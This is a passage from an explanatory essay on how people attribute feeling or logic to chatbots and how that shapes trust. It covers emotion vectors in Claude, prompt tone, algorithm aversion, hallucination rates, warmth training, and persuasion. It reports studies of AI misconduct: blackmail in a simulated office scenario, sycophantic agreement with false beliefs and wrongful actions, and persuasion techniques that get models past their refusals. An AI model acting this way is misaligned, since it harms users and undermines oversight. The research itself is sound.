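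The public and researchers disagreed more about what feelings are for. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the abilities on the list. The public's view helps explain why a chatbot can seem to feel. Someone who believes that only a feeling being can give good comfort, and who then receives good comfort from a chatbot, can validly infer that it has feelings, although that initial belief is the weak point in the argument.

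### Patterns of emotion inside a model

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for emotions in the model's calculations instead of its conversation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then fed the stories back in and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Each emotion had a characteristic pattern of activations, which they called an emotion vector.

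The researchers could also strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model was running. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a simulated office drama in which Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite. So the patterns influence what the model does. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" and does not claim that Claude feels them. It compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect how he plays the part.

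Even this limited claim has critics. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried a similar test without a language model, using only a fixed list of numbers for each word. Averaging these lists across the words in a story was enough to identify the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, although the stories never named the emotion. A story about grief presumably contains words like "funeral" that indicate the emotion. Finding a pattern for grief therefore doesn't show that a model has anything more than a good record of which words go together. This objection doesn't apply to the result from changing the patterns, which involved behavior, such as blackmail, that word lists can't produce.

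*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) addresses that result, arguing that the method cannot distinguish an emotion from the situations in which people have it. The pattern for "desperate" might stand for having run out of options, and a model trained on many stories about people in that position would be able to predict what they tend to do next.

Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, object that an emotion changes how a mind works as well as what it produces. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions. They see nothing comparable in Claude, which puts every word through the same fixed sequence of calculations. They also point out that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so a consistent vector for fear looks to them more like the concept of fear than like fear itself. This second argument is weaker, because the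 variation in human fear shows only that fear doesn't need a fixed signature, and something with a fixed signature could still be fear.

The two psychologists don't require a body, or even conscious feeling, for something to have an emotion. They accept that a crowd can have a collective emotion, and they would say that a language model had an emotion if its emotion patterns produced lasting changes in attention, speed and motivation. Having an emotion in this sense would not settle whether the model felt anything.

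### Does it help to say please?

If chatbots had feelings, or reacted as if they did, users might get better answers through politeness, pleading or threats. Many users believe these tactics work, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened.

The belief had some early support. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to the instructions for six models. They reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on a harder set.

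The detailed results are less impressive. On the easier tasks, the models averaged 51.65 without an emotional phrase and 51.98 with one, across all 11 phrases. The average reached 55.24 only when the researchers counted just the best-performing phrases, which a user could not have identified beforehand. On the harder tasks, where human experts would score 100, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61. When a program generated the instructions for these tasks, adding an emotional phrase did more than double the average, but only from 2.39 to 5.20, about half of what the ordinary instructions achieved without one.

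Later tests have mostly found no general benefit. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" and found almost no difference over all 198 questions. On single questions, the wording could make a large, unpredictable difference. With "please", GPT-4o did 61 percentage points better on one question and 63 points worse on another. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), the same team tried tips, threats and pleas on five models, including a threat to kick a puppy and the phrase about the user's career, and again found no reliable gain. A story about a mother's cancer treatment raised one model's score on engineering questions by almost 10 points. An email threatening to shut the model down lowered some scores because the models discussed the email instead of answering.

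For a while, evidence also suggested that rudeness made chatbots more accurate. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the user was very rude and 80.8% when the user was very polite. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap amounted to two right answers. When Dobariya and Kumar reran the same questions in February 2026, the gap shrank, with scores of 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) also tested four models on 570 questions from a standard exam for language models. The rude prompts included "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

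| Percentage correct | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about one. Flattery gave Flash Lite its lowest score but made little difference to Flash. A user who learned how to treat chatbots from one of these models would be wrong about the next. All four models tested are older or cheaper ones, so newer models may well behave differently. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), which covered three other models, found that rudeness did some harm in philosophy and law, but that the effect largely disappeared when all subjects were combined.

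A model doesn't need feelings for tone to affect its answers, because every word of a prompt, including an insult, enters the calculation. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put angry, sad, happy and other emotional sentences in front of school mathematics problems. One model, DeepSeek, scored 95.0% without them and between 94.6% and 95.4% with them. Rewording the problem lowered the score more, in one case to 88.4%. Emotional sentences made more difference on questions about social situations, where a person's mood is more likely to be relevant, but no single emotion consistently helped.

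Nearly all these tests count correct answers to exam questions, and emotion may affect other things more. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that encouraging and joyful prompts made models somewhat more accurate but also more sycophantic. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, found that ordinary human persuasion techniques made recent models more likely to agree to requests they should refuse. An emotional appeal is therefore unlikely to improve a chatbot's arithmetic, but it may make the chatbot more agreeable.

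## How does seeing a machine as logical distort trust in it?

Seeing a machine as logical can lead people to trust it too much or too little. They may follow its advice when better evidence contradicts it, or reject good advice because they have seen it make errors or think the task needs feeling. The same person may discount a chatbot's sympathy because a machine wrote it and accept its dates and figures for the same reason.

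### Accurate because a machine did it

The machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine's output is accurate and unbiased, is often sensible. A diner might check the addition on a handwritten bill but not on a printed one, and the printed total is nearly always right. The prices on the printed bill can still be wrong, though, because somebody typed them in. The assumption of fairness can fail in a similar way. A program that scores loan applications has no feelings about the applicants, but if its developers built it from the past decisions of prejudiced bank staff, it will probably repeat their bias.

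People's trust in a machine doesn't by itself show whether they are using this shortcut. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a seven-item scale to measure how strongly a person relies on the shortcut. They also identified six sets of words for machines that contribute to it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

The seven items are what statisticians call reflective, meaning that they reflect one underlying attitude, as a cough and a fever reflect flu. Someone who scores high on one item should therefore score high on the others. The six sets of words are formative, meaning that they make up the attitude, as income and education make up social standing, so a person can score high on one set and low on another.

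Not all six are compliments. "Fair" and "rigid" can describe the same behaviour, since a machine that applies one rule to everybody makes no exception for a deserving case. Guzman's interviewees Amy and Devon disagreed about this quality.

### When the machine and the evidence disagree

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. A driver who follows the satnav into a flooded lane, although he can see the water, makes an error of commission. If he misses a "road closed" sign because the satnav gave no warning, he makes an error of omission.

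Whether siding with the machine is a bias depends on how accurate it is compared with the person who disagrees. Suppose a hospital program and a nurse both check whether doses are safe. Each is right nine times in ten, they make mistakes independently, and safe and unsafe doses are equally common. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a doctor who always sides with the program gives it more weight than its record justifies. But if the program were right 99 times in 100, siding with it would be correct in about 11 disagreements out of 12.

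*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes two studies by Jaap Dijkstra that provide some evidence that people defer too much to machines. In the first, people considering logic problems agreed more with an argument from an "expert system", a program that applies specialists' rules, than with the same argument from a human. In the second, this preference persisted even after participants had seen the system make mistakes.

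People also defer to machines for reasons other than faith in their accuracy. Checking takes time. An employee who overrules the system must also explain herself if she is wrong, while one who follows it can blame the system. Institutions can defer too, as the British Post Office did when it relied on figures from its faulty Horizon accounting software to prosecute people who ran its branches.

### What mistakes do to trust

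Other experiments found that people are quick to abandon a machine that makes mistakes. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first study, 361 people played the part of university admissions officers. They read information about real business students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each student's percentile among their classmates. The model predicted the same percentiles from the same information.

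One group saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out. A second group made 15 predictions and saw their own results, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

In the group that saw both sets of results, the model's predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and the participants' own were off by about 27. Betting on the model would have earned people an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, and they were still among those least likely to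 choose it.

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had seen no results with people who had seen only that forecaster's results. In the airline study, participants ranked US states by their number of departing passengers, and the model's error was about half theirs.

| Study and forecaster | No results seen | Results seen | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
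| Students: model | 3.04 | 2.49 | 0.55 |
| Students: participant's own forecasts | 2.70 | 2.47 | 0.23 |
| Airlines: model | 3.75 | 3.34 | 0.41 |
| Airlines: participant's own forecasts | 2.92 | 2.78 | 0.14 |
| Students, repeated: model | 3.30 | 2.86 | 0.44 |
| Students, repeated: another person's forecasts | 3.11 | 2.79 | 0.32 |

These numbers are what one would expect if people thought machines should be perfect. People began with more confidence in the model and lost more of it. Expecting perfection is reasonable for some machines, such as a calculator, which is broken if it gets 7 × 8 wrong. But a model that predicts careers from application forms will always make errors, because the forms don't contain enough information, so it should be judged by whether anyone else makes smaller ones.

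But the participants may have learned more about the model than about themselves. They already had a lifetime's experience of their own judgment, while all they knew about the model was that "thoughtful analysts" had built it. The last two rows of the table help test this because the human forecaster in them was a stranger. Confidence fell by 0.32 in the stranger and 0.44 in the model, even though the stranger made larger errors. That gap is much smaller than when participants were judging themselves. The participants had also seen 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them some way off, so the studies don't show what a single error does to trust.

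A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Expecting perfection can't fully explain this, since a slight adjustment leaves most of the error in place. People apparently also dislike giving up control. Avoiding algorithms can make forecasts considerably worse outside the laboratory. The same paper cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use forecasting algorithms, although those that did made fewer errors.

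### Identical advice with two labels

Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's experiments who hadn't seen the model make errors chose it more often than they chose the human. Many writers have nonetheless cited these experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues then tested how people respond to advice when they know nothing about the adviser's record.

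In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. It was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. Some participants read that it was an average of other people's estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

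weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The average score was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for the people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice but only to 149 on the people's.

People preferred the algorithm without overtrusting it. Earlier research suggests that advice from one randomly chosen person deserves a weight of about 0.5, because averaging two guesses usually cancels some of the error in each. An average of 415 guesses deserves much more. Both groups gave the advice too little weight, but the group told it came from an algorithm got closer to the right amount. In a later experiment, national security professionals relied less on an algorithm than ordinary people did, and their estimates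 were less accurate as a result.

The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, so some apparent distrust of machines is confidence in one's own judgment. Most of the findings are consistent with people starting with high expectations of a machine and lowering them after seeing its errors. Dijkstra's second study is an exception, because its participants kept agreeing with the machine after seeing it make mistakes.

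### Tasks that seem to need feeling

Trust also depends on what the machine is for. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps, while patients prefer doctors who decide without consulting an algorithm. They cite Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), who found that people hesitate to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. Similarly, Longoni and Cian (2022) reported that shoppers favoured a machine's recommendations when they cared about practical qualities and a person's when they cared about pleasure.

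Someone who sees a computer as a logical machine that feels nothing will doubt that it can tell which joke is funny. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends over recommendation software for jokes, books and films. But a program can predict which jokes someone will like without being amused, by comparing her past ratings with those of thousands of other people.

Whether a task seems to need logic or human judgment is a poor guide to whether a machine or a person will do it better. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting people's health and behaviour, in which formulas were on average 10% more accurate than human forecasters. Many people would say such predictions need human judgment.

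People don't always reject machines for subjective tasks, either. In another of Logg's experiments, participants predicted how someone would judge a potential romantic partner. They gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from 48 people. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers in the field to predict the result, and those researchers expected the opposite.

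Qin, Lu and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies). According to MIT Sloan, it covered more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, that compared preferences for AI and for humans in a particular setting. Raters judged how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for human sensitivity or a personal approach. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not need personalization, as in predicting sales. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu explains that failing either condition is enough to produce aversion, so people may still reject a machine they consider highly capable.

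Personalization is broader than feeling. A taxpayer wants an adviser who understands her circumstances, whether or not he sympathizes with her. The objection that a machine cannot do this resembles the complaint in 1970s surveys that computers treat everyone as a number. The objection may weaken now that chatbots can take account of what users tell them about themselves. The coders' ratings can't prove that personalization caused the aversion, because settings that need a personal approach, such as medicine, differ from sales forecasting in other ways, including the stakes.

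A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, consumers responded less favourably to AI than to the alternative, by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI would be more favourable than about 42% of responses to the alternative, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Zehnle and colleagues argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, is "rapidly evolving", and often results from how researchers study it.

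An average over two decades combines reactions to early recommendation software with reactions to ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how people feel now. Chatbot use has grown quickly, which suggests that fewer people refuse to use AI altogether. But the AIMS survey found that fear of AI had grown too, so people may be using it more without liking it more. The finding that capability matters has better support. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 results from over 119,000 people, also identifies capability as one of the characteristics behind people's acceptance of AI.

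These reviews mostly measure preferences, and preferring a person isn't a mistake when the person is better at the job. To show that someone undertrusts a machine, a researcher also has to know how accurate the machine is.

### When a language model doesn't know

People often use language models to get answers, as they do calculators and search engines. Describing a model to them as a tool can raise their trust in its output. A calculator displays an error message when someone tries to divide by zero, but a language model that lacks a fact may produce a false sentence that reads just like a true one.

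Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, trace this partly to how developers test models. Most tests count only correct answers. A model that guesses a date will occasionally earn a point, but one that answers "I don't know" never will, so training a model to score well on such tests encourages it to guess.

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed a test that penalizes wrong answers. Its questions are meant to require expert knowledge of the field. The model can't search the web and is told to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

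The company calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, which is in effect a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

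The formula leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports the percentage of correct answers and a net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. Readers can use these figures to work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Guessing rate |
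|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |

Of these four models, Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers and the most wrong ones, and Argon gave the fewest of both. A user who can check answers quickly may prefer Fable's 68 correct answers, while one who can't would be safer with Argon. But a user who expects a computer to have the answer may think Argon is the worse machine, because it gave neither a fully correct nor a wrong answer to half the questions.

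The word "guess" is also partly an interpretation, because an answer counts as wrong whether the model made it up or learned a false fact from its training text. The questions are difficult and the model has no access to the web, so these numbers don't measure how likely a chatbot is to be wrong about an everyday question.

Companies can also use the same term for different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2% and then, within hours, as 2%. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51%. The change from 4.2% to 2% might have been a correction, but the gap between 2% and 51% almost certainly means the two companies were measuring different things.

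### How sure users are, and how sure they should be

Users don't see these rates when they read an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how confident people were in language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

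The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's confidence, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a user is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are correct. Her confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for correct and incorrect answers, so she can't use it to decide which 20 to check.

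Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Someone who thinks of the computer as a logical machine may mistake a long explanation for the steps of a calculation. Those steps are useful evidence if the reader can follow them and check for errors, but length alone is not evidence. When the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, so the ordinary explanations had left out information about uncertainty that the model's probabilities contained.

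The size of the gap will also depend on the model. On the difficult questions in the Artificial Analysis test, excluding those a model did not attempt or got partly right, about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were wrong, compared with about 21% of Claude Opus 5.5's. A user who had learned from Carbon how far to trust "AI" would trust Opus too much on questions like these.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not help much. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes a study in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting American football results. Both the people and the models tended to be overconfident.

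## How does seeing a machine as caring distort trust in it?

People judge warmth separately from competence, so a user can trust a chatbot in two ways. She may believe that it is on her side, or that what it tells her is correct. If she sees the machine as caring, the first belief may lead her to the second, and she may accept its advice about dosages because its replies about her divorce were kind.

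### Do people follow a machine that seems to feel?

Older research suggested that people trust a machine more when it seems human. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, cite experiments in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affects how well a car drives. They also cite de Visser and colleagues (2016), who found that people were slower to lose trust in human-like agents after seeing them make mistakes. This fits Dietvorst's finding that people lost more confidence in a statistical model than in a human forecaster. People seem to show human-like machines some of the leniency they show each other.

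But a driver who hears her car speak may think it is kinder, cleverer or both, and these experiments can't show which belief made her trust it. Colombatto and colleagues therefore measured the beliefs separately. In the summer of 2024 they asked 410 American adults to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

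The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate it was.

In the quiz, people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched to its answer more often, while those who credited it with more feeling switched slightly less often. People who rated it as more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow its answers in the quiz. A researcher using only a questionnaire would have concluded that seeing a mind in the machine makes people rely on it.

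Participants switched their answers in 58% of disagreements, but their accuracy barely changed because the advice was right 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as their own first answers. The quiz therefore shows whose advice people take, but not how much taking bad advice harms them.

Emotion also had little relevance to the task, since a source doesn't need sympathy to tell someone whether Colombia has more people than Germany. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional system as volatile or biased, and that the capacity for emotion may matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. Their results are also correlational, because researchers cannot assign participants to believe that ChatGPT feels fear.

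Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use a financial adviser program that was designed to seem more human in some versions than in others. They distinguished cognitive trust, which rests on the adviser's competence, from affective trust, which rests on its apparent concern for the client. People who found the program more human-like tended to trust it more in both ways, and so saw less risk in following its recommendations.

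That average combines opposite effects on novices and experts. People who knew little about finance, and so were least able to check the advice, saw a human-like adviser as more competent and its advice as therefore less risky. Human-likeness made the advice seem riskier to people who knew a lot. Reani and colleagues varied the design at random, but their analysis depends on how human each person found the program, so some of the pattern may reflect the kind of person who finds programs human.

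### Training a model to sound kind

A warm manner can do harm because developers who train a model to be warmer may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained each of the five models further on the rewritten conversations, and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

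The warm versions made more mistakes on all four question sets. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine and averaged 7.4. At that average, a model that had got 20 questions in 100 wrong would get about 27 wrong. The paper's summary gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points. The gap grew when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief.

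| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user says he is feeling down about everything and that he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model replies that it is sorry to hear he feels that way, and that he is right about the Earth.

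Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored lower on one. Most of the warm models therefore seem to have kept their abilities but become more likely to give a wrong answer in conversation. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

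The most likely explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people who want to be kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns to use more kind phrases may also learn to agree more, since the two usually appear together. Another possibility is that human raters reward warmth over correctness during training. Ibrahim and colleagues leave the cause open, and they don't think the trade-off is inevitable. A good therapist can disagree with a client warmly, and developers could train models on conversations like that.

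This study tested models from 2024, and large companies use more elaborate training, so the size of the effect may not apply to current chatbots. Its direction is still a reason not to take a kind manner as a sign of reliability.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to leave her sister's wedding early can't look up the correct answer, as she could for a question about the shape of the Earth, and a chatbot that tells her she was right to leave will seem perceptive. Cheng and colleagues studied this kind of sycophancy, in which a model endorses the user's actions rather than a factual claim.

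The researchers first compared 11 models' responses to requests for advice with people's responses to the same requests. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than the people did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes a user who had hung a bag of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

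Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect the people who receive them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels for which the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who got the supportive version.

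| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.04 higher | 1.04 higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends (1 to 7) | 1.45 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

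Agreeing with the chatbot's verdict raised people's trust in its ability and in its morals by similar amounts. One might expect them to respond to a flattering friend in the same way.

Neither experiment had a neutral adviser, so these numbers need careful interpretation. In the second, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified and "morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than flattery making them less so. The real quarrels were also ambiguous, so nobody can say which group ended up with the fairer view. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that people judged wrongly, since the forum had agreed that the author was at fault.

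The tone of the reply mattered much less than its verdict. In the first experiment, the researchers wrote half the replies like a close friend, with phrases like "I'm here for you", and half in a more mechanical style. The friendly style somewhat affected how people saw the chatbot, but didn't affect whether they thought they had been in the right.

Some participants described the chatbot in their own words as "objective" or "fair", about as often when it had flattered them as when it had not. These users had asked for an impartial verdict, as they might from a logical machine, and believed they had received one, so they had not simply mistaken the chatbot for a devoted friend. Praise from a machine that supposedly has no feelings about the matter is more convincing than praise from a friend, which is easy to discount as biased. The pictures of the computer as a logical machine and as an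 emotional partner can therefore reinforce each other's errors.

Agreement doesn't strengthen every kind of belief. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed a chatbot to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations could make people less confident for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that they could make people more confident. Someone with an opinion on housing has probably already heard the arguments for it, whereas someone who asks about a quarrel wants to know whether she behaved well, and approval gives her an answer.

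### Time with a companion

A relationship with a chatbot is harder to study than a single reply, because people choose for themselves whether to have a chatbot companion. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who used companion apps such as Replika more often rated ChatGPT as more conscious, while how often people used ordinary chatbots had no reliable link to their ratings. Companion apps may lead people to see minds in machines, or people who already see minds there may be more likely to install the apps. These frequent users also followed ChatGPT's advice in the geography quiz slightly less than others did, so they did not trust its answers more even though they saw it as more conscious.

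In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Random assignment can separate cause from correlation, but only for the conditions the researchers assigned.

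The trial is better known for finding that the people who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with others. Like Gallup's finding on loneliness, this is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to depend on it more, but that is a correlation too. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have felt after four weeks without it.

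Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use and seemed to come largely from feeling heard. A user can feel heard without being mistaken about the machine, and Turkle believed this was true of the students who confided in ELIZA. But a week is too short to show whether someone comforted by a companion every evening might stop calling her friends and be lonelier after a year.

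### Do machines persuade through emotion?

If people respond to chatbots as they do to friends, a chatbot should persuade best when it builds rapport. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) with 76,977 British adults, who each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

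Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. The two methods that most resembled what a sympathetic friend might do both did worse than the basic instructions. These were deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them, and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values.

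Telling the model about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried several ways of personalizing the arguments, some using the participant's age, politics and written reasons for her opinion, and none added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages persuaded little more than a single generic one. They also found no great advantage for conversation, but in the larger study a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Rapport might explain this, but a conversation also has room for more arguments and for answers to objections.

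The best predictor of persuasion was the number of claims that could be fact-checked. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. More claims also meant more false ones. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

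### Faster than a champion debater

Human persuaders can't produce facts at that rate, so comparing them with AI could help test whether facts are what matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against people in typed conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

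| Human persuaders | Opinion moved by the humans (points) | Further lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not reliably make them more persuasive.

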